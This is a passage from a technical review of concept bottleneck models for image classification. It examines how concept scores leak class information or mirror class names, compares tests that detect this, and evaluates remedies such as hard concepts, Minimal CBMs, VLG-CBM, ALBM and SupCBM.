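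Skirzyński and colleagues added a control in which they "corrected" concepts with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This shouldn't matter if the head relies on whether the concept is present, since no answer changes. They ran the control on robots for which a correction seemed likely to change the prediction. The next table compares the resulting change in accuracy with the change after true corrections, both in percentage points.

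| Model and concept list | Own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts from the labelling rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free CBM, list written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Label-free CBM, single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

In the label-free models, most or all of the harm came from overwriting the exact scores, regardless of the new answer. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on information in the scores beyond the concept values. Their procedure could also contribute to the harm, because it replaces a score with the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, which may produce combinations of scores that were absent from the head's training data.

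A class-name concept would probably pass this control, because rounding a "goldfish" score of 0.9 to yes leaves the prediction unchanged. Concepts that follow by-class labels should pass too, because a row of yes-or-no answers is enough to identify a species.

Replacing a model's concept scores with their true values is a more revealing test when each image is labeled individually. Skirzyński and colleagues did this for the first 25 species of CUB, using the crowdworkers' original answers for all 312 attributes. When every concept was set to its annotated value, a label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. With the same replacement, the accuracy of a CBM trained on the crowdworkers' answers rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. This would be expected if the label-free model's scores follow the species rather than the features they name. Part of the fall may be due to noisy answers and to score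 values unlike those the model saw in training, and the result comes from one run.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related test, which keeps a trained concept detector and replaces the label head. If the concept scores work only with the head they were trained with, they probably encode information in a way that other heads can't use. The paper found a lot of leakage on synthetic data without proper concept supervision, and mostly reliable concepts on CUB. Class names would presumably look very reliable in this test, because almost any head can use them.

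### Controls that could expose class names

None of these measures has a baseline that makes a class name stand out. Three simpler controls come closer, especially in combination.

*Irrelevant lists.* Several published studies compare concept lists with random strings or unrelated words, and Saralajew and colleagues mention a published score for how much irrelevant concepts contribute. A list that beats random strings by a wide margin may still be unsound, since a list of class names should also beat them easily at a small NEC.

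One test is to delete the suspect concepts. Two published experiments do this for class names. One compares LaBo with and without the names, and the other is the one-at-a-time removal described in *Explain via Any Concept*. Both results are hard to interpret because other concepts can compensate for the missing name.

The goldfish-or-tench head from the previous section shows how this happens. Its total is 8·"goldfish" + 1·"orange" + 1·"long, flowing tail" − 5, and a clear photograph of a goldfish scores 1 on all three concepts, for a total of 5. Without "orange", the total is 4 and the prediction stays the same. Without "goldfish", the total is −3 and the model predicts tench. If the developer then retrains the head, it can learn a weight of 3 for each remaining concept and a constant of −3, which gives the photograph a total of 3, and the model predicts goldfish again.

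A more informative version, proposed here, would delete the name together with its synonyms and paraphrases, then record accuracy for that class before and after retraining the head at a fixed small NEC. The drop before retraining shows how much the model relied on the name, and the recovery shows how much class information the other concepts contain. The developer would also need to delete ordinary concepts with similar weights for comparison. Even then, the test measures only reliance, because deleting a real and distinctive feature can cause the same drop as deleting a class name.

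*Predicting each class from one concept.* Margeloiu and colleagues published a form of this test when they trained CBMs on one knee x-ray concept at a time. To look for class names, a developer could use the trained model's scores directly. For concept j and class y, one would compute

A(j, y) = P(sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(x′)),

where x is a random image of class y, x′ is a random image of another class, and ties count as half. This is the AUROC for recognising the class from that one score. The developer would then look at the highest-scoring concepts for every class. This screening procedure is also a proposal. LaBo already computes something similar, but uses it to select the concepts that fit a single class and not to question them.

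In the four-class example, "goldfish" gets a value of 1 for its class, while "fins" gets 0.83 because it ties with tench. This reverses the order that mutual information gave and puts the class name first.

A high value is a reason to look more closely, because a real feature found in only one species, such as a scarlet shoulder patch, can also get close to 1. If the patch is visible in 70% of the red-winged blackbird photographs and in no others, a perfect patch detector gets 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85. Any value well above 0.85 means that the score is also high for blackbirds whose patch is hidden. Blurring the patch where it is visible is another check. Saralajew and colleagues cite one study in which the concept scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

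Neither check works for the concept "goldfish", because "goldfish" is true of every photograph of a goldfish. Someone has to read the concept and decide whether a person could recognise it before knowing the class. The screening only reduces the number of concepts they have to read.

### The tests against the three routes

The table compares the tests. "Tested" marks entries that rest on a published experiment, and the others are inferences from how each test works.

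| Test | Class-name concepts | Class-tracking scores | Irrelevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to class names | finds close synonyms, misses many paraphrases | misses | misses |
| Entropy | favours them | may favour them | finds them with SAIL, unreliable with CLIP (tested) |
| NEC | favours them | misses | limits them in most cases (tested) |
| CTL and ICL | miss a perfect yes-or-no score | find them with by-instance labels, can miss them with by-class labels | CTL finds them if the true value is set to "no" |
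| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | misses | finds them with by-instance labels, misses them with complete by-class labels | finds them if the relevant concepts don't already determine the class |
| Corrections with the model's own answers | misses | finds information in the exact scores only | finds information in the exact scores only |
| Corrections with by-instance labels | misses, since the true value gives the answer | can find them (tested, but not separately from other causes) | can find them if the true value is set to "no" |
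| Blurring the named part | doesn't apply | finds them (tested) | doesn't apply |
| Irrelevant concept list | misses | misses | finds the problem for the whole list, not for single concepts (tested) |
| Deletion | shows reliance, but other concepts can replace the name (tested) | shows reliance only | shows little if many others remain |
| One concept per class | finds them, along with distinctive real features | finds them if the share of visible features is known | misses concepts that work only in combination |

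## Changes to training and architecture that limit class information in concepts

List filters, CHILI, a few human labels, small image patches, non-linear encoders and a low number of effective concepts each address part of the class-name mirroring problem. Other remedies change what a concept score can contain, where its training labels come from, or which classes it can help predict.

### Hard concepts

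The oldest of these remedies is to make the concepts *hard* by converting every score to 0 or 1. Scores that keep their exact values are called *soft*.

Lockhart and colleagues show what the cut from soft to hard scores removes, using a dataset of points on a plane in four clusters centred on (−1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The concept is false for the lower two clusters and true for the upper two, while the class alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the class. But a probe that separates the upper clusters from the lower ones outputs roughly the height of each point, about −2, −1, 1 or 2, from which the class can be predicted. A classifier was right 85.6% of the time with soft scores and 49.5% of the time with hard scores, which is no better than guessing.

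Cutting scores to 0 or 1 also discards real uncertainty about a concept. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, one class consists of points for which nobody can tell whether the concept is true, so an uncertain score is good evidence for that class. Hard scores gave only 51.9% accuracy on this dataset. Lockhart and colleagues raised it to 95.2% by running the network many times with random neurons switched off, cutting each answer to 0 or 1, and averaging the answers. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at 49.7% with the same procedure, so it doesn't seem to bring the leaked information back.

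Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blame leakage on an incomplete concept list and a concept predictor that is too simple. Their remedy, as Makonnen and colleagues summarise it, keeps the concepts hard and adds a hard side channel for information that the list lacks. It also predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. Sequential prediction is slow, and after someone corrects a concept, the model has to use sampling to update the others.

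*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the class y that soft concept scores ĉ carry beyond the hard concepts c. By this definition, leakage is zero if the label head receives only c.

But hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, can carry class information too. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that the natural ways of preventing leakage don't fully work. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2021 paper as showing that adding meaningless hard concepts can make a model more accurate.

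Hard concepts offer no protection when every class has its own row of concept labels, as CUB's species do after the majority vote. Let kᵢ be the row for class i. A model that recognises the species and outputs its row produces only zeros and ones, so the cut changes nothing. A linear head can then turn the row back into the species with the totals

totalᵢ = Σⱼ (2kᵢⱼ − 1)cⱼ − Σⱼ kᵢⱼ.

Each concept the class has gets a weight of 1, each concept it lacks gets −1, and the constant is minus the number of concepts it has. The total is then minus the number of positions in which c differs from the class's row, so it is 0 for the recognised species and negative for every other. For example, if two species have the rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the scores c = (1, 1, 0) give totals of 0 and −2. This is why rounding barely lowered the accuracy of the readout in the CUB audit. Rounding preserves class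 names for the same reason, since their rows form the identity matrix.

### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. Their *Minimal CBM* penalises any information in a score beyond its concept.

Write zⱼ for the score of concept j and cⱼ for its true label. The excess is I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that the score holds about the image once the label is known. Almudévar and colleagues make this computable by giving every label a fixed target, gⱼ = 3 if the concept is present and gⱼ = −3 if it is absent. They also add normally distributed noise to the scores. Under these assumptions, the penalty reduces to a squared distance, and training minimises

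class error + β · concept error + γ · Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − gⱼ)²,

where fⱼ(x) is the score before the noise, and β and γ set the strength of each term. Suppose visible tails score 3.4 on goldfish and 2.6 on tench. A label head could use the difference of 0.8 to tell the fish apart. The penalty is lowest when both score 3, and then the score shows only that there is a tail.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from each concept list. They measured how much the scores still revealed about the withheld attributes once the listed concepts were known, as a share of the total uncertainty about those attributes. On Shapes3d, for example, the task was to recognise an object's shape, and they withheld the floor and wall colours. The next table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM under the strongest penalty. It also gives the class accuracy of a model that predicts hard concepts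 in sequence. MPI3D, like Shapes3d, consists of images that vary in a few controlled factors.

| Dataset | Withheld information, CBM | Withheld information, Minimal CBM | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, hard concepts | Class accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
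| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the withheld information, and class accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the collapse is not a defect, because concept accuracy stayed at 100%. They seem right, since the listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so the ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy must have come from something else in the scores. On Shapes3d, a weaker penalty left only 2.5% of the withheld information, yet the model still classified every image correctly, so removing most of the excess may not be enough.

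The penalty achieved very little on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues attribute incomplete removal to datasets with a lot of variation and to the limits of the image network. The squared distance may be another reason. If the network can't tell whether a concept is present and assigns it probability p, the score with the lowest expected penalty is 3(2p − 1), which lies between the two targets. Suppose tails are visible in 90% of goldfish photographs and 20% of tench photographs, and the network recognises the fish but can't find the tail. The best scores are then 2.4 for goldfish and −1.8 for tench, so the penalty favours a score that depends on the class. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 85%, so many scores there probably depended on the class in this way.

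The low figures for CUB are not very reassuring either. If the listed concepts are labeled by class and nearly identify the species, they also nearly determine the withheld attributes, so there is little left to measure. Even an ordinary network without concepts had a figure of only 3.8%.

To correct a concept in a Minimal CBM, a person enters one of the fixed targets, 3 or −3, whereas corrections to ordinary CBMs use a percentile of past scores. On CUB and CIFAR-10, the Minimal CBMs with weak and medium penalties gained the most from corrections, while correcting many concepts could increase the ordinary CBM's errors. On AwA2, all the models behaved almost the same.

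The penalty can't help if the concept is a class name. The label for "goldfish" is "yes" for every goldfish and "no" for everything else. If the model scores every goldfish 3 and every other image −3, the scores have no excess and the penalty is zero, but the label head can still identify goldfish from them. The formula removes only what the concept's own label doesn't explain, and here that label identifies the class. Neutrally worded concepts have the same problem when they are labelled by class, because a model can recognise the species and look up its row of concept labels without incurring a penalty.

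Irrelevant concepts are easier to deal with. If "magistrate" is labeled "no" for every image, its target is always −3, and a score that stays there can't reveal anything about the class. This needs proper labels, though. For a concept with continuous labels, the target is three times the label, so if the labels were CLIP similarities, the penalty would preserve any class information they contained.

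### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarities with labels from the object detector Grounding DINO. Srivastava and colleagues produce and use the labels as follows.

1. A language model lists visual features for each class, as in the label-free recipe.
2. For each training image, the detector receives the features listed for that image's class. It returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence value.
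3. Boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less drop out.
4. A concept gets the label 1 if one of the remaining boxes carries its phrase, and 0 otherwise. Concepts that never get a box leave the list, which should remove non-visual ones such as "loud music".
5. The concept probes learn to predict these labels. Some training images are crops of a single box, with only that box's concept marked as present.

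A bounding box is better evidence than a CLIP similarity that a feature is visible, because the detector has to locate the feature in the image. But step 2 ties the labels to the class, since a concept can get a 1 only if it is on the list for the image's class. Suppose the list for the cardinal contains "red beak" and the list for another red-billed bird contains "bright scarlet bill". Every photograph of the second bird then gets a 0 for "red beak", however clearly its beak shows, so a probe can fit these labels only by telling the two species apart.

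If the detector also reports nearly every concept it is asked to find, the labels become by-class labels. Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's concept labels. It found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of its detections were correct. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.20 reduced the share of present concepts it found to 87% and left the share of correct detections almost unchanged at 71%, so the confidence value does little to separate correct detections from incorrect ones.

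The boxes don't help when a concept phrase restates the class. The detector looks for "goldfish" only in photographs of goldfish and correctly draws a box around the fish, so the concept label exactly matches the class label. A paraphrase that the list filter misses has the same effect.

The cropping in step 5 most directly counters concept scores that track the class. Debole and colleagues describe it as a way to make concepts independent of the background, but it can also remove the rest of the bird from the image. Cropping with a probability of 20% left accuracy on CUB at about 75.8%, while cropping every time lowered it to 72.3%. Srivastava and colleagues report only class accuracy for this comparison, so the results don't show whether cropping made the concept scores more faithful.

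VLG-CBM loses very little accuracy. On CUB, with five concepts per class, it came within a percentage point of the 76.70% reached by the ordinary network it is built on. On Waterbirds, which puts CUB's birds on different backgrounds, both models got 69.83%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept layer doesn't harm generalisation. The result is also a little disappointing, because scores that depended on beaks and wings should have made the model less sensitive to the background. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues did better than an ordinary network in a similar test.

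VLG-CBM's explanations are shorter and more complete than those of earlier models. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with 49.21% for Label-free CBM. This result is almost guaranteed by training with five concepts per class, but it means a person can read the whole explanation. Annotators who compared the two models' explanations gave VLG-CBM an average of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally reasonable. They may have found a bird's typical features reasonable whether or not the photograph showed them.

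### A separate set of concepts for every class

In most CBMs, every class can use every concept. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* that such a model may recognise a tiger by the jungle or a dish by its smell. Their Attribute-formed Language Bottleneck Model (ALBM) restricts each class to its own concepts.

ALBM arranges the concepts in a grid. The language model GPT-4o sorts existing concepts into attributes such as colour, size and beak (37 of them for CUB), then fills the gaps until every class has a phrase for every attribute. For colour, the sooty albatross has "dark grey". If sᵢⱼ is the score of class i's phrase for attribute j, the total for class i is

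totalᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ.

The sum excludes phrases written for other classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ALBM classifies an image using only each class's essential concepts and so avoids spurious cues.

ALBM's examples show two problems with the phrases. First, one of the most heavily weighted concepts for baby back ribs belongs to the attribute "surroundings" and mentions coleslaw and baked beans, contextual cues of the kind ALBM was meant to exclude. Second, the aircraft attributes include "model" and "variant", and requesting an aircraft's model amounts to requesting its name. Among the top concepts for the 727-200 is "a variant of the Boeing 727 series", and one for the 707-320 mentions the 707-320B and 707-320C.

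The scores are a bigger concern than the wording. ALBM adds one trainable vector per attribute to the input of CLIP's image encoder, which then outputs a separate image vector for colour, for beak, and so on. For an image of class y, training minimises the average over all attributes j of

−log [ exp(s_yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ) ].

This is a classification loss. It is low when the image matches its own class's beak phrase better than any other class's, whether or not the beak is visible. Each attribute therefore becomes a small classifier for the class. For example, a photograph of a cardinal from behind still has to score highest on the cardinal's beak phrase.

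Zhang and colleagues trained ALBM on half the classes of each dataset, with 16 images per class, and tested it on both halves. ALBM sets the weights for a new class by averaging the trained classes' weights, giving more influence to classes whose names are similar to the new one's. The table also gives the best earlier CBM in their comparison, which is LaBo on every dataset except pets, where it is Yan and colleagues' model.

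| Dataset | Best earlier CBM, trained classes | ALBM, trained classes | ALBM, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 42.9% | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| CUB | 76.9% | 91.9% | 27.8% |
| Textures | 77.0% | 78.6% | 60.5% |
| Flowers | 87.6% | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| Food | 90.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Pets | 60.0% | 79.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet | 71.7% | 75.0% | 73.9% |

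ALBM was more accurate than the earlier models on seven datasets and less accurate on aircraft and food. Zhang and colleagues consider even comparable accuracy a good result because they think the earlier models got some of their accuracy from spurious cues.

The CUB results suggest otherwise. On trained species, ALBM's accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 86.4% for a direct linear classifier on CLIP's features. A bottleneck that only restricted information shouldn't beat a classifier without one, so the extra accuracy probably comes from tuning the encoder with class labels. On new species, ALBM's accuracy fell to 27.8%, while CLIP got 60.1% using only the species names. If the encoder had learned to recognize beaks and wings, it should have done better on new birds too. Across the nine datasets, training raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 77.2% on trained classes but only from 55.2% to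 58.2% on new ones. Borrowed weights and CLIP's poor matching of feature phrases could explain part of the gap, but concept scores that encoded the trained classes would produce the same pattern.

### Concepts supervised by the class label

Sun and colleagues go further with SupCBM, which has no trained label head. GPT-4 names five visible parts for each class and gives six descriptions of each part by shape, colour or size. In a fixed matrix, Iᵢⱼ is 1 if concept i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. Each class's score is the sum of its concepts' scores, lⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢIᵢⱼ.

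The concept labels come from CLIP. For each part, the procedure considers only the descriptions written for the image's own class and marks the two that best match the image as present. Every training image therefore has ten concepts marked as present. The procedure cannot mark a part as out of sight, so a goldfish photographed from the front still gets two descriptions of its tail.

The probes train on both these labels and the class label, with a loss of 0.7 times the concept error plus 0.3 times the class error. SupCBM reached 85.98% accuracy on CUB and 70.11% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 86.41% and 70.10% of classifiers without a bottleneck.

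Sun and colleagues argue that this design eliminates leakage. Take two classes, a and b. The concepts they share add the same amount to both totals, so only concepts unique to one class can make the totals differ. If a has no unique concepts, the totals should tie for an image of a, and the model doesn't use hidden information to distinguish the classes. (In practice b would get the higher total, since its unique concepts always have probabilities slightly above zero.) If both classes have unique concepts, only those concepts affect the choice.

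The argument is correct about which concept names enter the comparison, but it assumes that each score measures what its name describes. The class error works against that. Let pⱼ be the model's probability for class j, and y the true class. The class error changes with the score of concept i at the rate

Σⱼ (pⱼ − 1{j = y}) · Iᵢⱼ.

For a concept unique to the true class, the gradient is p_y − 1, which is negative, so training raises the score. For a concept unique to another class b, the gradient is p_b, so training lowers the score. Neither value depends on whether the concept is visible, so training raises the "scarlet shoulder patch" score for every red-winged blackbird, including those with the patch hidden.

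Tying concepts to classes keeps out irrelevant concepts. A concept such as "magistrate" can't influence a class that doesn't list it, and a fixed matrix can't learn to combine arbitrary scores. But ALBM and SupCBM do this by training the remaining scores to follow the class, which builds class-name mirroring into the concepts they keep.

Sun and colleagues support their claim with a deletion test on CIFAR-100 and a flower dataset. They removed the most important concepts first, on the assumption that a model with less leakage should lose accuracy faster. SupCBM lost accuracy fastest, ahead of LaBo, while a model with random concepts still scored about 90% on the flower dataset after its top tenth of concepts was removed. This is good evidence that SupCBM doesn't rely on irrelevant concepts. But a model built on class names would also fail immediately, because once "goldfish" is deleted, no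 other concept identifies a goldfish. Srivastava and colleagues add that how fast accuracy falls depends on how many concepts the model uses.

SupCBM's scores respond to some differences within a class. The model assigned different wing descriptions to three photographs of black-footed albatrosses, and only the bird with spread wings got "slight dihedral shape". Comparing photographs with and without the named part, as Kazmierczak and colleagues did for CLIP, would show how much the scores respond to such differences, but neither Sun's team nor Zhang's reports this comparison.
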